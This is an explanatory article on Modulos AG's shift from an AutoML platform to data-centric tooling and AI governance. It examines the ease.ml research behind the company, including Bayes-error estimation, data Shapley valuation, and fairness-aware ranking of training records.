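# Ce Zhang and Modulos AG: from data-centric AutoML to AI governance compliance

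## How Modulos began and what its AutoML software did

Modulos AG is a Zurich software company that the computer scientist Ce Zhang and the astrophysicist Kevin Schawinski founded in 2018 as a spin-off of ETH Zurich, the university where both did research. Its current product helps organisations document that their AI systems comply with laws and standards, mainly the EU AI Act, which imposes more duties on riskier uses of AI. Its first product was an AutoML platform, software that chooses, trains and tunes machine-learning models for a given dataset without an expert doing it by hand. The idea for the platform came from work on images of galaxies.

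### The astrophysics collaboration

As a doctoral student at Oxford, Schawinski needed to classify thousands of galaxies by appearance and found no software for the job, so he co-founded Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers began sorting the images online in 2007. By 2018 he led ETH's group on black holes and galaxies, according to his speaker biography for the machine-learning conference AMLD. Zhang worked in ETH's computer science department on making machine learning usable for people outside the field. *Ease.ml* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), a paper Zhang co-wrote, presented a service for more than ten ETH research groups from other disciplines. Another ETH professor introduced the two men by email, as WIRED reported in *Astronomers Deploy AI to Unravel the Mysteries of the Universe*.

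Their first joint result was a method for restoring images of galaxies. Telescope images are blurred and noisy, and the usual remedy, deconvolution, reverses the blurring. But many different sharp images could have produced the same blurred one. In *Generative Adversarial Networks recover features in astrophysical images of galaxies*, Schawinski, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had a neural network learn what galaxies look like, so that it could favour the likelier candidates. They took 4,550 images of nearby galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and added blur and noise by computer, which gave them pairs of degraded and original images without human labelling. They used these pairs to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. The generator repairs the degraded image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish repaired images from originals. The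 generator improves by learning to produce images that the discriminator classifies as originals.

The team scored the repairs in decibels, where ten more decibels means one-tenth the error. On very noisy images, the GAN scored 37.2 and two standard deconvolution methods scored 19.9 and 18.7, so the GAN's error was about one-fiftieth that of the better of the two. Its advantage was much smaller on the most lightly degraded images, where it scored 39.6 against 36.2, or about half the error.

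The network did badly on rare objects, such as an edge-on disk warped by a neighbour's gravity, because the training set had few or none like them. Schawinski raised the same worry about galaxies in the early universe in Nextgov's *Machine Learning Is Bringing the Cosmos Into Focus* (2017): "we might be training the neural net with the wrong galaxies." *The DAWES review 10* (2022), a survey of deep learning for galaxy images, called the work a "simple experiment", since the galaxies had been sharp before the team degraded them, and cautioned that GANs can add details that are not there. Others have kept working on the general problem, and Tsinghua University (2026) announced ASTERIS, a model that extracts very faint signals from deep-space images.

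Zhang and Schawinski put their code on space.ml, which the Royal Astronomical Society's release *Neural networks promise sharpest ever images* (2017) described as a joint initiative of astrophysics and computer science. A second paper, written with their ETH colleague Dennis Turp, followed in December 2018. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Science* (2019), the three used a generative model to alter galaxy images as if each galaxy had moved to a more crowded region, and the galaxies turned redder. They then varied dust and star formation separately, and found that falling star formation explained the colour better than dust did. Schawinski considered this a third way of doing science, alongside observation and simulation, while the cosmologist David Hogg thought it was a sophisticated form of observation. By the time the article came out in March 2019,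 Schawinski had left academia to run Modulos.

Zhang stayed at ETH. In a notice about the university's new AI centre, Modulos (2020) called him an ETH assistant professor and the company's Head of Research. In September 2024, six years after the founding, Modulos (2024) made Simone Severini its Chief Revenue Officer and recognised him as "the third Co-founder", citing his part in conceiving the product and his involvement from the beginning. The company's current facts page lists Schawinski and Severini as the co-founders in its leadership and omits Zhang, but OnlineInfo.ch (2026), which republishes the Swiss commercial register, still listed him as a board member in June 2026.

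### "The wrong level of abstraction"

In a post on the company's website, Zhang and Schawinski wrote that Modulos grew out of frustration with the galaxy work. The results were exciting, but the tools were too hard for "otherwise capable people such as astrophysicists". They said AI was "at the wrong level of abstraction", because using it required understanding most of the underlying mathematics and the low-level tools that researchers build it with.

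The founders compared AI with data storage before databases. Organisations with a lot of data once needed specialists to build a storage system for each application. That system could not be used for anything else, and every change meant more work for the specialists. With database software, users can now load their data and query it, and trust that the mathematics behind the query is right. The founders wanted AI to work the same way. Someone who knew their data well and needed a prediction would upload the data, and the software would build and train a reliable system.

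The analogy describes well where the labour goes, but it is weaker on trust. If a database's software works, the answer to a query correctly reflects what somebody stored. A trained model makes predictions about cases that nobody stored, and these can be wrong even when every line of code is right, because the examples were unrepresentative or mislabelled, or because the new case is unlike any of them. The astronomer Kai Polsterer told Quanta Magazine that software that estimates the age of a galaxy will also output an age for a picture of a rotting fish. The founders had met a milder version of this problem with their own warped disks. Their condition that the user knows the data "really well" is therefore important, because that user has to notice when an answer makes no sense.

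### What AutoML automates

Ghosh, Urry and colleagues (2020) built a network, GaMorNet, by hand in *Galaxy Morphology Network*, and their work shows which decisions AutoML is meant to take over. GaMorNet sorts galaxies by how much of their light comes from the central bulge and how much from the disk.

They began with 100,000 simulated galaxies whose true proportions they knew. The network trained on 90% of them. The other 10% were validation data, held back to check whether the network had learned something general or had only memorised its examples.

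Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it. After each small batch of examples, every weight w changes to w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small constant called the learning rate. If η is too large, the weights overshoot, and if it is too small, training is slow. The builder has to set η before training, and settings of this kind are called hyperparameters. Ghosh and colleagues tested values on the validation data and chose a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 64 images.

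Two other decisions come earlier. The first is how to extract features, which means turning raw data into quantities a model can use more easily, for instance by condensing two hundred overlapping columns of a table into ten. The second is what kind of model will learn from those features, such as a set of decision trees or a neural network. All these decisions interact. For example, a learning rate that suits one network can ruin another's performance.

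AutoML treats the whole bundle as one search. *Automated Machine Learning* (Shen, Yongqi Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides such systems into a search space, which holds the permitted combinations, a search algorithm, which picks the next one to try, and an evaluation strategy, which scores it. Trying every combination is impractical, so good search algorithms learn from earlier trials. One common method, Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for each untried combination, and the algorithm next tries one with either a good predicted score or high uncertainty.

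AutoML software already existed before 2018. Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues (2026) recall in *Thank You, and Farewell* that their free package auto-sklearn, which used Bayesian optimization, won six of the ten phases of an AutoML competition in 2015 and 2016. Modulos's contribution was a product that a company could use without a programmer.

### Using the platform

Users first chose a task. Modulos' *Technical Features of the AutoML Platform and Solutions* lists regression (predicting a number) and classification (predicting a category), each from tables or images, and forecasting from tables of data over time. Users also picked one of 11 objectives, the score that the search would try to raise. It was easy to pick the wrong one. For example, if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud. The F1 score, also on the list,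 reveals this failure because it depends on how many of the frauds a model catches and how many of its alarms are real.

The user then uploaded a dataset, which could contain tables, images or both. Modulos gave the example of X-ray scans combined with general patient data. According to IEN Europe's *Automated ML Platform* (2020), a type of trade notice that suppliers provide or approve, the user dragged the dataset in, marked the column to predict and any information to ignore, and selected the feature extractors, models and optimizer.

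The search drew on 11 feature-engineering modules and 10 models, including tree-based models and neural networks. If every pairing were valid, there would be 110 combinations before setting any hyperparameters. In its product sheets, Modulos called the search "systematic, and unbiased" but did not name the algorithm. The astronomer Aritra Ghosh, who used the platform, said it ran new models based on its previous results, which is consistent with the kind of search described above.

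After the search, the user compared the candidates, using plots that helped explain how each one behaved, and downloaded the best or any other. The download was a set of Python scripts that the customer owned and could read, change and run on any machine, in the cloud or in-house, without further payment. All solutions had the same programming interface, so a customer could later replace a model with a better one without changing the surrounding software. Customers could also install the whole platform on their own computers, which kept their data on the premises. This may have mattered more to a hospital or a bank than the quality of the search.

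Modulos aimed the product at "professionals with limited AI expertise" in its brochure, where Schawinski spoke of democratizing the use of AI. The company also offered consulting there on developing use cases and designing a business case, which it said clients had asked for. Those clients evidently needed help deciding what to predict and why before they uploaded their data, and the software did not provide it.

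Astronomers continued to use the platform. The Institute for Astrophysics at PUC, a university in Chile, ran it on its supercomputer, Geryon. In an interview published by Modulos, Ezequiel Treister, a professor at the institute, told Schawinski that students used to lose weeks or months to software libraries that didn't work, but that AutoML let them go straight to the scientific question. He spoke about teaching and motivation but gave no measurements.

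### The GaMorNet comparison

The closest thing to a measured result is a post in which Schawinski compared the platform with GaMorNet. Ghosh, then at Yale, had started GaMorNet in early 2018 knowing very little about machine learning. He needed seven or eight months to reach a working version, and three to four months of the project were spent only on building and tuning the network. Modulos ran its AutoML software on a machine with one GPU, the type of processor used to train most neural networks. Schawinski wrote that after two weeks of computing, the software "had reached similar performance levels".

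The saving in labour is believable, and Ghosh's account explains it. Working by hand, he managed at most one model a day. He submitted a job, slept, looked at the result in the morning and decided what to change. At that rate, three to four months allows about a hundred trials. Ghosh and colleagues report that a training run took only around an hour, so much of the calendar time was spent waiting for a person to make the next decision. A program that starts the next trial as soon as the last one ends removes that wait.

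"Similar performance" is much harder to assess. The company ran and reported the test, and Schawinski and Turp, both at Modulos by then, co-wrote the GaMorNet paper, so neither side of the comparison is independent. Schawinski's post gives no scores and doesn't specify which of GaMorNet's results AutoML matched: 93.55% accuracy on simulated nearby galaxies, 88.33% on simulated distant ones, or at most 5% misclassified among real galaxies after retraining. The misclassification rate also depends on a threshold chosen by Ghosh and colleagues, who called a real galaxy disk- or bulge-dominated only when the network gave that answer at least 80% probability and labelled the rest indeterminate. This made the classifications much more accurate but left more galaxies undecided, so another model's error rate is comparable only under the same rule.

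The two weeks also exclude the time Ghosh's team had already spent preparing the data. They had simulated the galaxies, blurred them to match each telescope and added noise sampled from real images. For the retraining on real Sloan galaxies, they picked 10,000 from each class, because with unequal numbers the network did well on the common disk galaxies at the expense of the rarer bulge-dominated ones. A search over models and hyperparameters makes that correction only if somebody has included it. Ghosh saw AutoML as a tool for people who have already "spent enough time" getting to know their dataset and have cleaned it. Matthias Feurer, the main developer of auto-sklearn, went further in *Making Machine Learning More Accessible With AutoML* (2025), an interview for the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML). He said that understanding the problem and improving how the data are collected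 often matter more than tinkering with the model. By then, Modulos had made data the focus of its next product, a 2022 platform that ranked training examples by how much harm they did.

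## The ease.ml research and its methods for measuring data quality

By then, Zhang's group at ETH had spent several years working on methods for ranking training examples. This work was part of ease.ml, a family of research prototypes that guide non-experts through building and running a machine-learning application. The project began in 2017 as a response to too many scientists wanting to use the same computers.

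### From shared computers to an eight-step process

The group ran 24 GPUs for researchers in fields such as astrophysics, biology and meteorology. Li and colleagues write that the group first gave everyone direct access to the machines and a shared Google Calendar, but this failed in less than two weeks. Standard scheduling software then stopped users from interfering with each other but did not prevent waste. One user spent a week on five GPUs trying to improve a model that was already 99% accurate.

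The 2017 system chose models for its users. A user declared the shape of the inputs and outputs, for example colour images of 256 by 256 pixels and three classes, and uploaded examples. The system found the neural networks that fitted and trained them one at a time. At each step, it estimated which untried model was most promising for each user, then trained the one for the user with the most to gain. On image classification, with twenty datasets standing in for users, it reached the same overall quality up to 9.8 times faster than the rules of thumb users had followed before.

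By 2021 the group had moved from studying training speed, and then automation, to studying the whole process of building an application. In *Ease.ML: A Lifecycle Management System for MLDev and MLOps*, a paper for the database conference CIDR, Aguilar, Dao and colleagues (2021) argued that non-experts already had plenty of powerful tools but struggled to know which to use when. They based this hypothesis on four years of work with scientists and with industrial partners "via our spinoff company, Modulos.ai". Schawinski was a co-author, affiliated with Modulos.

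The paper's hypothetical user knows her data well, can write a short Python script and can run an AutoML system, but has never built a real application. Most of the eight steps address a mistake or question that the group repeatedly encountered among such users.

| Step and component | What happens | Mistake or question behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data ingestion (DataMagic) | Software converts documents and other files into one format, generates extra examples and proposes values for uncertain entries | None listed |
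| 2. Feasibility study (Snoopy) | Software estimates the best accuracy that the data allow | Hoping for over 90% accuracy from very noisy data |
| 3. Cleaning (CPClean) | A person corrects dirty records in order of their likely effect | "What should I do to further improve accuracy?" |
| 4. Acquisition (Market) | A person labels new examples in order of their likely value | The same question |
| 5. AutoML | Software searches for models, and searches again when a new type of model appears | Wondering whether a newly published method would work better |
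| 6. Continuous integration (ci) | Software tests each new model against the user's conditions | Using too small a test set, or the same one too often |
| 7. Model selection (ModelPicker) | A person labels a few fresh examples to find the best current model | Applying a model trained on February's data at Christmas |
| 8. Debugging | Errors in production lead to advice on cleaning or new data | The question behind steps 3 and 4 |

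AutoML, the core of Modulos's first product, is only the fifth step. If the earlier feasibility study gives a "no", the user cleans or collects data and runs the study again. The user starts the resource-intensive model search only after a "yes". The eighth step had no software component of its own.

### Estimating the best possible accuracy

The feasibility study estimates the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any model could reach on a task with the data as they are. This rate is often above zero. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic et al., 2021) gives examples of errors that a better neural network can't fix, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One photo fits both "rooster" and "peacock" but is labelled only "rooster", and another shows a pie but is labelled "pizza".

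For any input x, the best guess is the most probable label, which is wrong with probability 1 − max p(y|x). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs. The label probabilities are unknown for real data, so the Bayes error has to be estimated. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) presents Snoopy, a system that estimates it using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example.

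Suppose there are two labels, and 10% of practically identical cases carry the rarer one. The best possible model is then wrong 10% of the time. The nearest neighbour's label is itself a random draw from those cases, so it disagrees with the new case's label 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart turned this relationship into a general bound in 1967. With C classes, a nearest-neighbour error of R and unlimited data:

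R ≥ Bayes error ≥ R / (1 + √(1 − C·R/(C − 1)))

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.18 / (1 + √0.64) = 0.10, which equals the true value. If the noise were concentrated in a few kinds of input, the true value would be higher than the right-hand side. Snoopy uses the right-hand side as its estimate and compares it with the user's target. Here it would label a target of 85% accuracy realistic and a target of 95% unrealistic.

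Real datasets are finite, and in raw images even the nearest neighbour may be quite different. Snoopy therefore first uses pretrained neural networks to convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together. It tries more than 15 such transformations and keeps the lowest estimate. A limited sample tends to push the estimate up. Transformations can also push it up, because they can lose information but never add any. The lowest estimate should therefore be the closest to the true value, unless Cover and Hart's lower bound is itself far below that value. Renggli and colleagues saw no sign of that in their experiments as long as label noise stayed below about 80%.

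Nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, so the team tested the estimates by replacing a known share of the labels with random ones and checking whether the estimate rose as theory predicts. For example, if the original error is near zero, randomising 20% of the labels across ten classes should raise it to about 18%. On six image and text datasets, Snoopy's estimates were usually as good as or better than those from simple models and AutoML packages, and Snoopy was usually much faster. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it took about 16 minutes on one GPU, while a single fine-tuning run of a strong network took almost 10 hours. After the user corrects some labels, a repeat run is nearly instant because the nearest neighbours stay the same.

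Logistic regression, a much simpler model, did slightly better than Snoopy on two datasets of film reviews, however, and Snoopy took almost 8.5 hours on a large collection of business reviews. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of embedding. On one of the film-review datasets, a poor choice doubled the gap between the estimate and the best known result. An "unrealistic" verdict is therefore the less reliable of the two, since poor embeddings or too small a sample may have caused it. Snoopy also plots how the estimate changes as examples are added, so the user can see whether it is still falling.

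Snoopy's financial benefit depends on the price of labels. In a simulation with GPU time at $0.90 an hour and labels at 0.2 cents each, running Snoopy between small rounds of cleaning was much cheaper than retraining an expensive model each time. At 2 cents a label, labelling made up most of the total, so the cost of computing hardly mattered.

### Choosing which records to clean

*Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes CPClean, a method for handling tables with missing values. It lists several candidate values for each gap, which together give a huge number of possible complete tables. If all of these tables lead to the same prediction for a case, further cleaning can't change that prediction. CPClean asks a person to fill in the record that should most reduce disagreement among the predictions for a validation set, and stops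 when they all agree. On four datasets, this recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost to crude gap-filling, but the share of dirty records that needed cleaning ranged from 15% to 93%. The experiments used only nearest-neighbour models, three of the datasets had artificial gaps, and a program stood in for the person by picking the candidate closest to the true value. Perhaps the more useful result is that HoloClean, a respected automatic tool that fills gaps with their most likely values without regard to the model, left accuracy lower than crude gap-filling did on two of the four datasets.

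### Valuing training examples

The method for ranking examples began as a way to divide a buyer's payment for a model among the people whose data trained it. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, used the example of a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients uploaded encrypted medical records. They based each person's share on the data Shapley value, which is a training example's average contribution to model performance over all orders in which the examples could be added. The Shapley value comes from game theory and is the only division that pays out exactly the total, treats equal contributors equally, gives nothing to those who never contribute, and adds up across several uses of the data. An example that lowers performance on average has a negative value, so the values are also useful for finding bad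 data.

Exact values are usually impractical to compute because the calculation needs the performance of a model trained on every possible subset of the data. N examples have 2^N subsets, so twenty examples require about a million models. The values are usually approximated by sampling random orderings of the examples, but this still requires a lot of retraining.

For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Jia and colleagues found a shortcut. Take one test case and sort the N training examples by distance from it, with example 1 the closest. The classifier looks at the K nearest, and its score is the share of those K that have the right label. Write [i correct] for 1 if example i has the right label and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

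v_N = [N correct] / N

v_i = v_(i+1) + ([i correct] − [i+1 correct]) / K × min(K, i) / i

The calculation starts with the farthest example and moves to progressively closer ones. It is short because swapping two adjacent examples affects the score only if exactly one of them has the correct label and fewer than K closer examples are present. The last factor accounts for how often the second condition holds.

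If K = 1 and three examples have labels that are wrong, right and right, from nearest to farthest, the farthest gets v_3 = 1/3. The middle one's label is also right, so v_2 = 1/3. For the nearest, v_1 = 1/3 + (0 − 1) × 1 = −2/3. Averaging over the six possible orders of adding the examples gives the same values. The mislabelled example turns a right prediction into a wrong one in the four orders where it isn't added first. Each of the others raises the score from 0 to 1 only in the two orders where it comes first. The values add up to zero, which is the classifier's score with all three examples.

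When there are many test cases, each example's value is the average of its values across them. Sorting now takes most of the computation. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to ten million examples, and the exact method was up to a thousand times faster than sampling.

The drawback is that the values describe a nearest-neighbour classifier, whatever model the user trains afterwards. An example far from every test case has almost no value by this formula but could still shift a logistic regression's decision boundary. The values also depend on the distance measure. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023) describes nearest neighbours as the only commonly used model, to its authors' knowledge, for which exact values can be computed efficiently. Jia and colleagues needed about N^K steps even for a version that gives closer neighbours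 more weight, and work on weighted variants continued in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026).

Data Shapley values have a separate problem when used to choose a small, good training set. Suppose 70% of test cases resemble two identical training examples, A and A′, and 30% resemble a third, B. Each example has the right label for its own group and the wrong one for the other. With K = 1, the formula gives A and A′ 0.35 each and B 0.30. Someone who keeps the two highest-valued examples keeps both copies and gets 70% accuracy, although A and B together would give 100%. Valuing the copies equally is fair when paying contributors, but the second copy adds nothing once the first is in the set. A simple rule against duplicates would do better. Data Shapley values look more suitable for finding mislabelled examples, which tend to do harm whatever else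 is in the set.

In real applications, a model rarely learns directly from the tables that people maintain. Software may first join a list of customers to a list of purchases, so one wrong customer record can spoil many training rows. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) introduced DataScope, which traces values back to the original records. It tracks which inputs each training row depends on, then uses a nearest-neighbour classifier as a stand-in for the user's model.

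The team tested DataScope by repairing the lowest-value data first and then training models that included logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Neither is a nearest-neighbour model, so this also tested the nearest-neighbour stand-in. DataScope was up to 10,000 times faster than sampling and about as good at guiding repairs, often better. For joined tables, however, the exact calculation is still slow. Its time grows with the fourth power of the number of records, so ten times the data could take 10,000 times as long. When each record produces at most one training row and K = 1, the time grows only slightly faster than the data.

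### Testing new models with fewer labels

Software teams use continuous integration, in which every code change must pass automatic tests before it goes into the product. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019), which Schawinski again co-authored for Modulos, adapted this practice to machine learning models. A user can require, for instance, that a new model be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one and differ from it on at most 10% of predictions.

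The difficulty is that a test set is only a sample, so a measured accuracy may be off by luck. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of labelled examples needed to keep the error within ε, except with probability δ:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 0.999 reliability (δ = 0.001), the number of labels required is 6.91 / 0.0002, or about 34,500, if only errors in one direction count. It rises to about 38,000 with the two-sided version in Hubis, Wu and Zhang's *Quantitative Overfitting Management* (2019).

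Reusing a test set increases the number of labels it needs, because each result gives the developer a hint about its contents. After 32 pass-or-fail results there are 2^32 possible histories, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. Because δ is inside a logarithm, the number of labels grows much more slowly than the number of histories. At 0.9999 reliability, one test takes 46,000 labels, and 32 tests on the same set with visible results take 157,000. Using a fresh test set each time would take about two million.

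Comparing a new model with an old one is even harder because both accuracies are uncertain. The plain method needs about 642,000 labels for 32 comparisons with visible results. Successive models are usually similar, and the system uses this to reduce the number. When two models make the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so the example doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. If they agree on 90% of cases, the difference varies much less from sample to sample, and a tighter inequality reduces the requirement to 67,000 examples.

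Most of those examples don't need labels. Two models' predictions are enough to check whether they agree, so people have to label only the tenth on which they differ. Renggli and colleagues put this at 2,188 labels for each new model, or about three hours' work at five seconds a label. But their formula for that figure allows for only one comparison. A tenth of the 67,000 examples needed for 32 comparisons would be about 6,700 labels.

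They tested the system on eight successive models from a competition to detect emotions in text. The plain method would have needed 44,268 labels to compare the models to within two points at 0.998 reliability. Because consecutive models differed on at most 10% of cases, the 5,509 examples published by the organisers were enough. Under all three conditions they tried, the system kept the seventh model in use and rejected the eighth, which was consistent with the models' accuracy on the test data.

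The guarantee holds only while new data resemble the test data, and the system doesn't detect when they no longer do. It also doesn't support the F1 score, so it would be poorly suited to evaluating models for rare events such as fraud.

### From accuracy to trust

In a 2021 overview, Renggli, Zhang and colleagues wrote that a model's accuracy, fairness and robustness are "often a reflection of the quality of the underlying data", and that improving the dataset is therefore often among the best ways to improve all three. On this view, trustworthiness is partly an engineering problem, to be handled with measurements and repairs at each stage of a model's life.

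The tools lagged behind the idea. The same overview acknowledges that CPClean, Snoopy, ci and ModelPicker all focus on accuracy, and presents them to other researchers as, in some ways, "examples of failures". Aguilar and colleagues likewise acknowledged that the whole eight-step design "overwhelmingly focuses on a single target metric, i.e., accuracy". Their framework also assumes that the true, fully corrected dataset always gives the best result.

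That assumption is reasonable for accuracy but doubtful for fairness. DataScope improved on this by letting the user choose a fairness measure as the goal and rank records by their effect on it. Karlaš and colleagues used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Suppose every income in such a table is correct and fewer women than men earn above $50,000. A model trained on these records could still miss high-earning women more often than high-earning men, even though there are no errors to clean. The records that harm fairness most may be accurate, and someone has to decide whether to remove them, reweight them or collect more data on women.

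## The data-centric platform of 2022

Modulos added the ranking of training examples to its product with version 1.0.0, released in May 2022. The company called its approach data-centric AI, which means improving a model mainly by improving its data and automating the model search. The term was already in wider use. MIT's course page *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI* cites a 2021 Forbes article about the computer scientist Andrew Ng's campaign for it.

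The company's profile on startup.ch attributes the change to software that could now find good models, which left the data as the limit. Zhang made a similar case in *Towards Understanding End-to-end Learning in the Context of Data*, a talk for database researchers. He said that most AutoML platforms ranked in the bottom half on the raw data from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. That is good evidence that model search isn't enough, but weaker evidence for cleaning data. Kaggle competitors all receive the same data, so the winners probably owe more to better features than to better labels. The launch release, Modulos (2022), instead cited an estimate that data scientists spend up to 80% of their time curating and cleaning data.

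### A loop around the data

Bruderer (2022), Modulos's head of product, described seven steps:

1. The user uploads training and validation data, and the platform checks them and computes statistics.
2. The user defines the task, and AutoML finds and trains models.
3. The user picks one model by its score, speed or size.
4. The user measures that model's performance, as a baseline.
5. The user sets a goal, such as higher accuracy or fairness, and the Data Quality Management (DQM) feature returns a list of the training examples that most hurt it.
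6. The user cleans those examples, and the platform retrains the model.
7. The user downloads the model and puts it to work.

Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the model is good enough or stops improving. The model search now happens once, near the start, and the user spends the rest of the time on the data.

### How DQM ranked examples

Version 1.0.0 had three DQM modules: Shapley values, influence functions and missing-label detection. Bruderer names them but does not document the calculations, so it is unclear whether, for instance, the Shapley module used the nearest-neighbour shortcut. In their standard forms, the first two methods take training data, validation data and a goal, and return a number for each training example.

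An influence function estimates how a trained model's score would change if training had left out one example, without retraining the model. It combines two derivatives, one measuring how the example affected the model's weights and the other how the validation score responds to a small change in those weights. This method suits models such as logistic regression and neural networks better than decision trees. Version 1.0.0 added both logistic regression and neural networks, although Bruderer doesn't connect them with DQM.

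The two methods can disagree. Suppose a clerk enters the same mislabelled record twice. Removing one copy changes nothing while the other remains, so each copy's leave-one-out score is zero. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which one copy is added before the other. If the two copies are the nearest neighbours of a test case and a third, correct example is farther away, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each copy −1/6 and the correct example 1/3. Influence functions approximate the leave-one-out score, so they can miss duplicated errors that Shapley values reveal. In their DataScope paper of April 2022, Karlaš and colleagues favoured neither approach and thought future systems should support both, which Modulos did a month later.

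Missing-label detection deals with examples that have no label. In the company's demonstration, DQM selected the ones it estimated would add the most information once a person labelled them.

All of this depends on good validation data. Bruderer's first step has the user upload "dirty training and validation datasets", whereas Aguilar and colleagues assumed that ease.ml's validation data were entirely correct. If both sets contained the same mistake, correct training examples would look harmful. In the DataScope experiments, Karlaš and colleagues used tasks with two classes and by default flipped each training label with 50% probability, so the labels carried no information about the true class. The ranking still found the wrong labels because the validation labels were correct. Modulos let users supply their own validation set, so a careful customer could check a small one by hand.

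### The MNIST demonstration

The most detailed published test of DQM is in the release notes for version 1.1.1, which extended the feature to images. Bruderer used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The team removed the labels from 25% of the training images and mixed up the labels of another 25%, then trained a model and used DQM to find ways to improve its accuracy.

Of the 24 images at the top of the list, 14 had no label, eight had a wrong label and two had a correct one. Bruderer compares the two correct labels with about seven expected by chance. That figure is two-thirds of the ten labelled images on the list, since two-thirds of all labelled images were correct. The probability of getting two or fewer correct labels by chance is about 0.3%, so the ranking clearly found wrong labels. Finding the 14 unlabelled images is less impressive, since anyone can find blank labels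 by sorting a table. DQM chose which blanks to fill first, but the demonstration doesn't test that choice separately.

After two rounds of cleaning, which covered 40% of the training data, accuracy had risen by several percentage points and matched the result on fully clean data. Half the data had been faulty, so at least a fifth of the faults remained, and fixing them was evidently unnecessary to reach that accuracy.

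Bruderer reports no accuracy curve for random cleaning, so it is unknown how much of this was due to the ranking. Someone who reviewed a random 40% of the images would have left about 15% of the dataset unlabelled and 15% mislabelled. On a dataset as easy as MNIST, a model trained on those labels might still do nearly as well as one trained on clean data. Bruderer also doesn't specify whether the accuracy was measured on the validation data that guided the cleaning or on separate test data, which would be fairer.

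Karlaš and colleagues did include these checks, repairing labels in random order for comparison, measuring accuracy on separate test data and repeating each experiment ten times. In an example with half the labels wrong, which Ease.ML published with the DataScope code, every Shapley-based ranking beat random order, and the nearest-neighbour version reached peak accuracy after half the repairs. These findings support the method and make Modulos's result more believable, but they are not evidence for the company's implementation.

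Artificial noise also makes the problem easier than it usually is. Randomly mixed-up labels are unrelated to the image's content, so they conflict with the correct labels of similar images. Real errors often form patterns. If an inspector consistently passes one type of cracked machine part, most similar examples carry the same wrong label, and the few correct ones look like the errors. Labels for machine parts are also harder to check than those for handwritten digits, because judging a part may require an expert. In an overview of data valuation, appliedAI likewise found that discarding low-value examples tends to help, but how much depends on the initial data, the model and the accuracy of the values.

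Modulos compared its approach with a statistical method on more realistic credit data, which included missing values, outliers and incorrect information. *Revolutionizing Retail Credit Risk Management*, the company's summary of that whitepaper, claims "net superior results" in cost, profit and losses but gives no figures.

### Ranking loan records by their effect on fairness

The user only had to choose a different goal to use the ranking for fairness. Version 1.0.0 offered equalized odds, which requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. Modulos' *Exploring AI Fairness in Consumer Lending* explains the measure with personal loans. Among applicants who would repay, men and women should have the same chance of getting a loan, and the same should hold among applicants who would default.

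Karlaš and colleagues reduced this to one number, the larger of the two gaps. Suppose a model approves 90% of the men and 70% of the women who repay, and 30% of the men and 20% of the women who default. The gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the unfairness score is 20. A training record does harm if it tends to raise this score. For example, if a woman repaid her loan but the bank recorded her as a defaulter, the model would learn to reject applicants like her.

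In Modulos's own lending example, the first models were accurate but treated men and women differently, as measured by equalized odds. DQM identified the records that worsened this measure. Bruderer writes that "cleaning and/or removing" them gradually made the model fairer, but gives no scores from before or after.

Cleaning records is very different from removing them. If the woman's record is wrong, correcting it makes the data both more accurate and fairer. But if the flagged records belong to women who really did default, perhaps because they were paid less, deleting those records may close the gap, but the model will then underestimate the risk for similar applicants. Some of them will get loans they can't repay. Deleting the records also hides any difference in pay without reducing it.

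Removing records can also make the data less representative. Maran, Modulos's financial services specialist, noted that a bank may have few records of women because fewer women used to have jobs and qualify for loans. Deleting some of those records leaves the model even less to learn from. The ranking also misses creditworthy women whom the bank rejected in the past. The bank never learned whether they would have repaid, so they count in neither of the rates that equalized odds compares. A model could satisfy equalized odds on the bank's records and still reject women like them. Collecting more data would be a better remedy than deleting records.

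Even correcting errors can reduce fairness. In the DataScope experiments on census data, every repair replaced a wrong label with the right one, yet the fully clean dataset produced an unfair model. The best method recalculated the ranking after every repair and kept the model fair until near the end, when the remaining repairs all made it less fair. Someone who cared only about the fairness score would have stopped there and knowingly left errors in the data.

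Recalculation mattered because DataScope determines at the start which groups and which of the two rates show the largest gap. Repairs can change which gap is largest, and the old ranking can then be misleading. Modulos's loop could recalculate between rounds, but each MNIST round covered about a fifth of the data, which is a lot to change based on one ranking.

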